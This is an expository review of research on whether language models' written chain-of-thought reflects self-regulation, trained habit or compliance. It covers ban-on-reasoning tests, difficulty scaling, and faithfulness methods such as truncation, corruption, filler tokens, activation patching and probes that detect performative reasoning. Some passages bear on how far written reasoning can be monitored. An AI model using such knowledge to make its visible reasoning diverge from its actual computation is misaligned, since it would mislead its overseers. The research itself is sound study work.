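Individual models differed widely from these averages. On GSM8K, the share of long answers to the ordinary request ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Size doesn't explain the difference. Among six larger models that Ariel and colleagues tested afterwards, the share was 41 per cent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and close to zero for a Mistral model nearly ten times as large. Finding out how far a particular model complies with the request therefore requires testing that model.

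### How many long answers contained reasoning

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another language model to check about 2,500 of the answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state, such as a calculation or a deduction. Its ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. Almost none of the short answers contained such a step. Among the long answers, 63 per cent contained one on GSM8K, 68 per cent on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

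Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a better estimate of how often models reasoned after a request for the answer alone: about 27 per cent of all answers on GSM8K, 29 per cent on MATH-500 and 14 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. The readings cover only the ordinary request. If the same proportion held under the outright ban, models reasoned in about a fifth of their answers there, which is still far too often for simple compliance. But the padding looks like trained habit, since restating the question breaks the request without helping with the problem.

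The unrequested reasoning improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long answers, those answers were correct 38.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9 per cent for answers with requested chain-of-thought. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the one sentence that asked for the final answer, some models reasoned more under one wording than another. In every model where the share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points, accuracy rose with that share, while forced accuracy stayed flat. So the text was useful, though it could have served only as scratch paper, without any tracking of mistakes.

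### What the request adds and what the reasoning adds

How useful chain-of-thought appears depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship model, on 398 MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode off. Accuracy when they asked for chain-of-thought was 2.7 percentage points higher than when they asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when they forced one.

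The difference arises because 79 per cent of the model's requested answers were long, and every long answer that the judge sampled from this model contained a reasoning step. If long answers score as well as chain-of-thought answers and short ones score like forced answers, the request can improve only the short answers, which make up 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 of the total. The expected gain is then 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

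Written reasoning added about 16 points to Qwen4-Max's score, but asking for it added only about 3. An experimenter who had only the smaller figure might conclude that the model's chain-of-thought has little effect on its answers, but the model had already reasoned in the condition meant to exclude reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had nothing to prevent this, and they say that the 2025 findings of Meincke and colleagues also rest on requested answers.

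The forced baseline also has a weakness, because starting a model's reply can change more than how much the model can reason. One Qwen model seldom showed its working when asked for only the answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2 to 50.7 per cent when the researchers began the answer for it. For a model like that, the accuracy gap between forced answers and chain-of-thought doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

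### Signs of need, and how examples override it

Ariel and colleagues also found that models given the same request wrote long answers more often when questions were harder. They measured a question's difficulty for each model by how often the other models got it wrong in the forced baseline. On both mathematics benchmarks, each additional 10 percentage points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. For example, a model that gives long answers to 40 per cent of questions with a difficulty of 20 per cent would give them to about 55 per cent of questions with a difficulty of 80 per cent, because the odds would be 1.11⁶, or about 1.87, times as high.

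The effect is modest but appeared in most of the models, and the request can't explain it because the request didn't change. But harder questions may also be longer or look more like questions that are solved step by step in textbooks. Other studies of reasoning length and difficulty have the same problem.

The best evidence for compliance comes from the five answer-only examples. They cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent, and the share fell in 28 of the 29 models. They also lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points on average. In the forced baseline, where the models were already prevented from reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. So the examples gave the models useful information about the task but did more harm by stopping them from reasoning. Most models followed the pattern of the examples even though the problems still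 required working.

A few examples of bare answers suppressed the reasoning more effectively than an outright ban. If the models had been reasoning because of a firm judgment that the problem needed it, the examples should have worked no better than the ban. The result makes more sense if much of the reasoning comes from a learned expectation about what an answer looks like, which the examples can replace.

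### The form of the answer

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted reasoning steps directly, so padding doesn't affect their results. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen3, with built-in reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. A language model again judged whether the text contained a reasoning step, and its labels matched those of five human readers in 98.8 per cent of cases on a sample of 600 answers.

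| Kind of question | Answers with reasoning, no instruction about it | Answers with reasoning, told to answer "without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Forbidding reasoning almost eliminated it from yes-or-no answers but left it in most open-ended ones. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on open-ended questions, but only slightly on yes-or-no ones. The models seem to have kept reasoning where it helped most, as self-regulation predicts.

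But the open-ended questions were all mathematics and the others weren't, so the difference could reflect the subject as well as the kind of answer required. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in all three forms for one model, Qwen3-32B. With no instruction about reasoning, the model reasoned in 90 per cent of its answers to the open-ended versions, 87 per cent for multiple choice and 37 per cent for yes or no. In one example, the model was told to find the area of a rectangle from its diagonal and give the answer without any reasoning. It gave only the answer when the question listed four options or proposed an answer to confirm, but it set up an equation and solved it when it had to produce the number itself.

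Lei and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes more computation than recognizing one. If so, the model reasons more because the task requires it. But properly checking whether the area is 50 requires the same equation as finding it. The model may instead have learned to give short replies to yes-or-no questions, in which case the difference in length would come from the form of the question.

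Their results by subject raise the same doubt. On multiple-choice questions with no instruction about reasoning, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 60 per cent of its answers in science and mathematics, where its accuracy was 91 per cent. It reasoned in only 4 per cent of its answers in the humanities, where its accuracy was 72 per cent. A model that reasoned whenever it was likely to fail would have reasoned more in the humanities. Qwen3-32B might still be reasoning where it helps, since working through a calculation can correct a wrong sum but can't supply a forgotten date, and the reasoning may account for some of the high score in science. These figures don't show whether the model has a good sense of when to reason or a habit of writing out anything that looks like mathematics.

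Asking a model to reason doesn't always make it do so either. When Lei and colleagues told the models to think step by step, GPT-5.4 still mostly gave answers without reasoning to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

They also tried opening the reply with "The answer is" on four of the models, but didn't cut the reply short as Ariel and colleagues did. In some replies, the models put reasoning where the answer should have gone. In others, they gave an answer, reasoned about it and then gave a different one. On open-ended questions, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 83.8 to 32.8 per cent. These results show how much the models depended on writing before they answered, and why a forced answer needs a strict length limit.

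### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Prompts can also include instructions about how a model reasons. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions from mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with an instruction for the reasoning before the answer: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters or avoid commas.

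No model followed the instructions in more than 25 per cent of its reasoning traces, and the average was 15.6 per cent. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same instructions to reasoning written in the main response, the average was 57.3 per cent, so the models could often follow them there. In one case, the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words about the sum of 10 and 5. Its reasoning began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", and continued.

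Success varied greatly between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use, but no model managed to reason in JSON or in capital letters. The results for word limits slightly overstate how well the models followed instructions, because Kwon and colleagues set the limits at a length that about a fifth of traces would meet without any instruction.

This test differs from forbidding reasoning because the prompt also told the models to think step by step. The models often failed to produce the kind of reasoning requested, so it is hard to see the traces as text written to satisfy the prompt. But the result doesn't support self-regulation either. Solving a problem doesn't require commas or lower-case letters, so a model that was adjusting its reasoning to the task could have left them out. The models' continued use of them points to trained habit.

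Kwon and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, which rewards correct answers and places little weight on how the reasoning is written. In a small test, they trained one model on examples of reasoning that obeyed instructions, and its obedience rate rose from 11 to 27 per cent. The models also obeyed less often on harder question sets, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in 2026, likewise reports that current reasoning models are poor at controlling their written reasoning.

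### What the test can rule out

A model that reasons after being clearly told not to is not simply complying with its prompt. A mathematics problem could itself count as a request to show working, as it would in an exam. But then every case of a model reasoning because a problem requires it would also be compliance, and the objection that the model is merely complying would no longer distinguish the two. Models may still have a trained habit of writing working after anything that resembles an exam question.

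Changing the request can't rule out trained habit as the explanation for the reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that models kept reasoning when they weren't asked to, often did so even when forbidden, and padded some of their reasoning, all of which trained habit would predict.

The opposite result, in which a model stops reasoning when told to, is even easier to misread. The model may have been complying all along, or it may use writing to regulate its work and also be obedient enough to stop. The children who stopped rehearsing also gave up something that had helped them. A model that writes no reasoning may still be computing internally, which is why Lei and colleagues limit their claims to visible text.

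The test is therefore best at showing how much of a model's reasoning depends on being asked for it. That share varies widely between models. It is very small for Qwen4-Max on mathematics, but the 2022 language model that Kojima and colleagues tested seems to have needed the request for nearly all of its reasoning.

### Permission to write nothing

Asking and forbidding each push the model in one direction. Another control is to tell the model that it may write something or leave the space empty. Dadfar (2026) used this control in *When Models Examine Themselves* when asking models to describe their own processing, a task where the pressure to produce something is unusually strong. The prompt asked for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when the model encounters the question "what are you?", and then for one final word. It added that "something activates. Or nothing does", and that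 the model could choose to do nothing and give no word.

In some runs, the model used the option to stay silent and produced nearly empty entries, with final words such as "NOTHING". Dadfar takes this as a sign that the prompt didn't force the descriptions in the other runs. But the near-empty runs he describes came from a version of the prompt that also told the model it was "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority", so the model may have written nothing to comply with that hint. Both versions permitted silence, so there is no way to tell how much less the model wrote because of the permission. A demand for 1,000 entries is also a strong request to write, whatever the prompt says afterwards.

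Giving permission works better with a task that has right answers and a prompt that doesn't ask for text elsewhere. Fernyhough and Fradley gave this kind of permission when they invited children to talk aloud if they liked. The block-play prompt used by Liang and colleagues did not, since it never mentioned that the child could play in silence.

For chain-of-thought, the experimenter could tell the model that it is free to write working before its answer or give the answer alone. This prompt would be compared with one that asks for reasoning, one that forbids it and one that doesn't mention it. The order of the two options would be swapped in half the trials, in case models favour whichever comes first. Making the model answer the same problems without working would show which ones it gets wrong that way. If it chose to write working mainly for those problems, neither the permission nor a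 habit of always writing working could explain the choice.

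## Changing the difficulty of the task

An experimenter can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the task's difficulty to see whether the model's self-directed text increases with difficulty, as children's private speech does. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which people of any age talk to themselves more when they first struggle with a task and less as they master it. Difficulty therefore depends on both the task and the performer, which makes it hard to measure for a language model.

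### Stray remarks on long lists

Liang and colleagues used this design in their serial-recall experiment. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, a list of items and the instruction "Now recall the list in order". The prompt didn't mention strategies or feelings. More advanced models did too well at the task to be useful.

When the lists had 100, 200 or 300 items, the model's output included remarks such as "its a more challenge", "as best you can" and "of the alphabet". When the list had seven items, the model recalled it easily and made no remarks. Liang and colleagues suggest that cognitive strain can bring out private speech in a model, as it does in children.

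The request stayed constant while the need varied, as the test requires, but they report very little about the results. They don't give the number of runs or how often remarks appeared, so the three remarks could come from three runs in ten or three in a thousand. They also don't report how well the model recalled the long lists.

The long lists also gave the model far more text to read and write. Suppose it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of inserting a stray remark after each item, however hard the list was. The chance of at least one remark would be 0.7 per cent for seven items and 26 per cent for 300. A long but easy list, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, would show whether length alone is enough to produce such remarks, as would a seven-item list placed after several pages of other text.

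Two of the remarks may not be self-talk. GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat, and both "as best you can" and "of the alphabet" fit grammatically onto the end of "Now recall the list in order". Liang and colleagues read "of the alphabet" as a recall strategy, but the model may just have been finishing the experimenter's sentence. They also didn't compare recall with and without remarks, so there is no evidence that the remarks helped. They call the results preliminary, and the experiment is mainly a reason to run a larger one.

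### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Most studies of difficulty count the tokens in reasoning models' chain-of-thought, because these models write enough text to measure. Ariel and colleagues found that harder questions drew long answers more often, but the models could have been responding either to difficulty or to how the questions looked. A researcher has to know exactly what a model has seen in training to separate the two.

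In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch only on mazes. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and solved each with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route. The model learned to write out a log of the search and then the path. The number of operations A* needs exactly measures a maze's difficulty and doesn't depend on the model.

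On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and the length of its log roughly followed the difficulty. On mazes generated by other algorithms, this relationship weakened, and for one type it disappeared. The model also solved five of 100 grids with no walls, where it just had to walk to the goal. On some of these grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

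Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the text reflects how close a problem is to the training data, and that the apparent response to difficulty is "approximate recall". This is a little too strong, because the model had never seen the 1,000 test mazes and must have followed the search to some extent to write logs of about the right length. It had learned to adjust its text to difficulty, but only for one kind of maze. It also learned only by copying logs whose length already matched the difficulty, whereas reasoning models usually have reinforcement learning as well.

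The empty grids still show that a model can write a very long response to an unfamiliar problem even when the problem is trivial. Longer reasoning on harder problems is therefore weak evidence of self-regulation if the harder problems are also less familiar.

### Longer on hard questions, shorter when correct

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four large reasoning models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with 20 attempts per model at each question. They then sorted the questions into three equal groups by how often the model got them right. The mathematics results for one model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, are typical.

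| Questions | Average tokens, correct answers | Average tokens, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,300 | 11,100 |
| Medium | 11,400 | 17,100 |
| Hard | 12,400 | 16,800 |

Hard questions drew up to about three times as much reasoning as easy ones. But on the same question, shorter attempts were more likely to be correct. When Hassid and colleagues took only the shortest of this model's 20 attempts at each mathematics question, it scored 63.4 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for the longest.

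The first result is partly circular, because the difficulty ratings came from the model's own success rate. If rambling causes mistakes, the questions on which a model rambles will be rated as hard, and length will appear to respond to difficulty when the rambling actually raised the difficulty rating.

The second result doesn't show that long reasoning is harmful, since a model may write more because an attempt is going badly. Hassid and colleagues also trained one version of a model on short solutions and another on long solutions to the same problems. The version trained on short solutions scored 57.9 per cent on mathematics and the other scored 56.0 per cent, a difference too small to explain the gap between the shortest and longest attempts.

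They then counted reflection markers, words such as "wait" or "however" that often open a reconsideration. One model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, averaged 95 in its correct mathematics answers and 352 in its incorrect ones. Longer texts have room for more markers, but incorrect answers usually had more even among texts of similar length. This pattern would be expected if the model detected that something was wrong, but if it did, that wasn't enough for it to correct these answers.

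People and reasoning models seem to spend extra effort differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared their attempts at the same visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. People spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The contrast was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where the models made very few errors. Because of the contrast, Wang separates registering difficulty from deciding how much more work to do. Self-regulation requires both abilities, and a correlation between length and difficulty is evidence only for the first.

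### Puzzles that grow

The best-known study of reasoning length and difficulty, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

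The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which they stopped solving the puzzle at all, their reasoning became shorter, although most models were far below their token limits. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning. On moderately hard puzzles, the model usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late, so the long reasoning was useful. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. The model keeps reasoning when it no longer needs to, as we would expect from a trained habit. Some of this extra text may be performative reasoning, which continues after the model has internally settled on its answer, but the text alone can't show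 when the model settled.

The prompt may have contributed to the overthinking. Its instruction on what to include "when exploring potential solutions in your thinking process" could suggest exploring several. But the instruction was the same at every size, so it can't explain the rise and fall in length.

The paper drew several replies. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) argues that the models were cutting their answers short to save space. In one replication, a model broke off its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs can't cross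 in a boat that holds three. In a preliminary test with few trials, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and several wrote one.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about the river crossing and dropped the unsolvable puzzles. They rejected the explanation that the models were saving space, with good reason. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255. Saving space would not explain an illegal move so early.

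In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and the number of tokens per request still rose and then fell.

Their river-crossing results separate the puzzle's size from its difficulty. With room for four in the boat, the model solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs without writing much more, because the pairs can shuttle across in a repeating pattern. Its reasoning was longest with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The rules and the request stayed the same, so this is better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi results that the model writes more when the puzzle requires it, although each version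 was run only ten times.

It is less clear why effort falls on the hardest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues see a limit in how reasoning models use computation, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly recognizes a task it can't do. Giving up on a hopeless task can be self-regulation, and the children in Fernyhough and Fradley's study also talked most at difficulty levels they could just manage. But when two copies of Gemini worked on the Tower of Hanoi together, they kept writing at length while moving the same disks back and forth. If the model had recognized that the puzzle was beyond it, it should have given up there too.

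Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model was less familiar with the larger river-crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web, and they advise against comparing difficulty between puzzles.

### Measuring difficulty without the model

A sound test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's own successes and failures, such as the time people take to solve the same problems. De Varda and colleagues used this measure in 2025 for seven kinds of reasoning task, according to Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). Within a task, the correlation between people's times and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 0.57.

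Longer questions take people longer to read, which complicates comparisons with human times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled statistically for question length, and the correlation remained strong for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, found no general match between reasoning length and human times on a task with invented words.

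Familiarity is harder to hold constant, since outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. The best approach is to compare problems that look almost the same. Hu and Wang did this with arithmetic, for example by pairing sums that require carrying a digit with sums that don't. Across two models, three settings for reasoning effort and several such contrasts, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning showed the same difference. A habit of writing more after longer questions can't easily explain this, but a habit of writing more for sums with carrying could, if the solutions to those sums were also longer in the training data.

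### Measuring whether the extra text helps

Even if the length of the reasoning matched the difficulty of the problem perfectly, the text might not help the model solve it. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of de Varda's tasks and also removed it entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. They suggest that the model has learned from its training data to write more for harder problems, without using the extra text to solve them.

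This objection is strong, but more so for some tasks than others. Hu and Wang found that the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic, so it could hardly have changed accuracy there. Removing the reasoning is a better test, but only on problems that the model can't solve without it. Wang left arithmetic out of the comparison with people because every reasoning model got nearly all of it right.

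A model's reasoning can also be useful without getting longer on harder items. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching maps to street-level photographs, with difficulty based on how long people took. Further training made a small Qwen model more accurate, but afterward it wrote about the same amount for easy and hard items. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote more as the items got harder.

An experimenter should therefore measure how much reasoning raises accuracy over a forced answer at each level of difficulty. Suppose reasoning raises a model's score from 95 to 96 per cent on easy problems and from 30 to 70 per cent on hard ones. If the model also writes much more on the hard problems, it is adding text where reasoning helps. If the gain were one point at both levels, the same increase in length would look like habit.

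## Editing the reasoning and reading the model's internal state

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning shows how much the reasoning helps overall, but only ten lines in a hundred-line chain-of-thought may matter. If a line regulates the model's work, something the model does later must depend on it. Suppose a model writes "that can't be right, the total should be smaller" and then recalculates. If an experimenter changes the remark to "that looks right" and the model recalculates anyway, the remark wasn't guiding the model.

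Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, putting mistakes into it or replacing it with meaningless filler. They can also leave the text unchanged and predict the answer, before the model writes it, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Reading activations can show when a model settles on an answer, but researchers have to change something to find out what the answer depends on.

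### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all three kinds of edit on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and began each of its replies with "Let's think step by step". Its reasoning was short by today's standards, averaging four sentences.

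The truncation test involves cutting the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asking the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences did not affect its answer. The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, compared with less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions.

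In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one question, 30 per cent of an invented people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The second model changed the 24 to 20. The chat model then calculated 20 per cent of 30 per cent as 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2 per cent.

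| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

(The last two columns are approximate averages over all the places where Lanham and colleagues made the edit.) The model depended most on its reasoning in the two sets where it did worst without reasoning, as we would expect if the text mattered more when the model needed it. But greater dependence didn't always come with a greater gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

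On seven of the eight sets, a smaller version of the model, with 13 billion parameters, more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter version did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without writing out its reasoning. In a separate test on addition, models also depended less on their reasoning when the sums were easier.

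An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the reasoning has been corrupted than when it has been cut. The model may not have used the altered sentence, or it may have detected and corrected the mistake, which would be the best evidence of self-regulation.

### Mistakes near the stated answer

The result of a corruption test can also depend on where the reasoning states the answer. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can copy that line without using the steps above it. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* by giving a small Qwen model the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell by only four points, from 96 to 92 per cent.

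In another test, Garcia left every step correct but changed the answer line to a wrong number. Accuracy dropped to zero or nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, but a Qwen model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1 per cent of the time. Among the models tested, the problem seems to affect mostly the small ones.

The solutions came from the benchmark, so the experiment shows how models read finished reasoning, not how they use their own reasoning as they write it. It still gives an alternative explanation for many corruption results. Truncation may have the same weakness, because the last sentence removed is usually the one that states the answer. Garcia recommends first checking whether the model can answer from the question alone, then noting where the reasoning states the answer, and finally corrupting every part of the text instead of one chosen part.

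### Replacing the words with filler

Filler tests separate the content of the reasoning from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning collected for the question, and accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets. Wei and colleagues got a similar result with dots in 2022. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording either.

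Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran a more precise version of the test on GPT-4. They asked it to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "CAT" becomes "FDW". Without reasoning, GPT-4 decoded almost nothing at most shifts. When it wrote out one decoded letter per line before giving the word, its accuracy averaged 32 per cent.

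The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the same lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. In both versions, accuracy fell to about the level without reasoning. Both versions still asked for one line per letter, so following the step-by-step format wasn't enough, and GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters.

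Some newer models can get part of the benefit from filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots between the question and the answer for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add a number to a fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" With dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent on this task and from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. It rose by only three points when the model had to add two facts. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less. A Qwen model of similar size gained nothing on addition.

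To test whether the models were using the dots, Brauer and colleagues moved the stored internal state at the dots from one question to another. The two questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, DeepSeek V3 gave the other question's answer in 13 per cent of cases, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. The dots looked the same in both questions, so the model must have been storing something about the particular question there.

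This changes what a filler test can show. Suppose a model scores 30 per cent with a forced answer, 60 per cent after a row of dots and 90 per cent after written reasoning. Only 30 points of the apparent 60-point benefit of reasoning could then depend on what the model wrote, because the dots alone produce the other 30. An experimenter who did not test the dots would attribute all 60 points to the text.

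### Answers that bypass the reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the model's internal state instead of the words. They ran a small Qwen model on a question with written reasoning and again without it. They then replaced the first run's internal state at the reasoning positions with the corresponding state from the second run, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. For comparison, they made the same replacement at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning.

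If A is the fall from replacing the reasoning and B is the fall from replacing the random positions, their measure of influence is (A − B) / (A + B), with a minimum of zero. If A is 3 and B is 1, the influence is 2/4, or 0.5. The "bypass" score is 1 minus the influence, so it is highest when the reasoning matters no more than the random positions.

The influence was zero on both factual questions, at most 0.13 on three arithmetic problems, and 0.37, 0.56 and zero on three logic problems. The model got the logic problem with the highest value wrong, so an answer can depend heavily on reasoning that leads to a mistake.

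Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypassing is the dominant pattern, but their evidence is thin. The main results come from eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters. The paper also gives the highest influence as 0.375 in one place and 0.56 in another. The scores are averages over the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing, and two arithmetic problems that averaged no more than 0.13 reached the maximum of 1 in some layers. A zero can also mean that the answer was just as sensitive to changes elsewhere, which seems to have happened in at least one logic problem. The study is more useful as a description of a method than as an estimate of how often models ignore their reasoning.

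### Finding when a model has settled on its answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) both edited the chain of thought and read the internal state of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux has exam questions from 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

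At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the option that the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. They had three ways of doing this:

- A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to read information from a model's activations. Theirs used the activations for all the text so far.
- A forced answer, for which they closed the reasoning early and wrote the beginning of the answer.
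- A reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text so far and named the option that the model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

A probe can mislead if it learns to solve the questions itself. When Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, it reached only 28 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the real probe on R1, so the real probe was probably reading information already present in the model. The probe's design also mattered. A simpler one that looked at a single token at a time reached 32 per cent, and a researcher who used only that probe might have concluded that R1 wasn't settling on an answer early.

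On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, and the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved gradually. R1 had often settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning on the easier MMLU-Redux questions, but not on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues divided the reasoning into 20 equal parts and smoothed the accuracy curves. In each part, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy rose with how fast the reader's did, then averaged the differences. They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

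| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call the result the performativity rate, but 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7 per cent of the reasoning was performative. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85 to 95 per cent, while the reader's rises from 43 to 95 per cent. Over the full length of the text, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.52, so the rate, which is the difference between them, is 0.42. The reader's slope is steeper because its accuracy starts much lower, while the probe's accuracy has little room to rise. The measure also misses some performative reasoning. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the reader from beginning to end, the slopes would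 be equal and the rate would be zero.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. Part of this contrast could come from the probes, which Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU-Redux and applied to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. The probes were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answers need no training and show the same contrast. The gap between probe and reader probably also depends on the reader's instructions, which were to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

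The prompt told the models to analyse each question step by step, so all this reasoning was requested. In one example, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the final answer with over 90 per cent confidence. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Both compliance and trained habit predict this behaviour.

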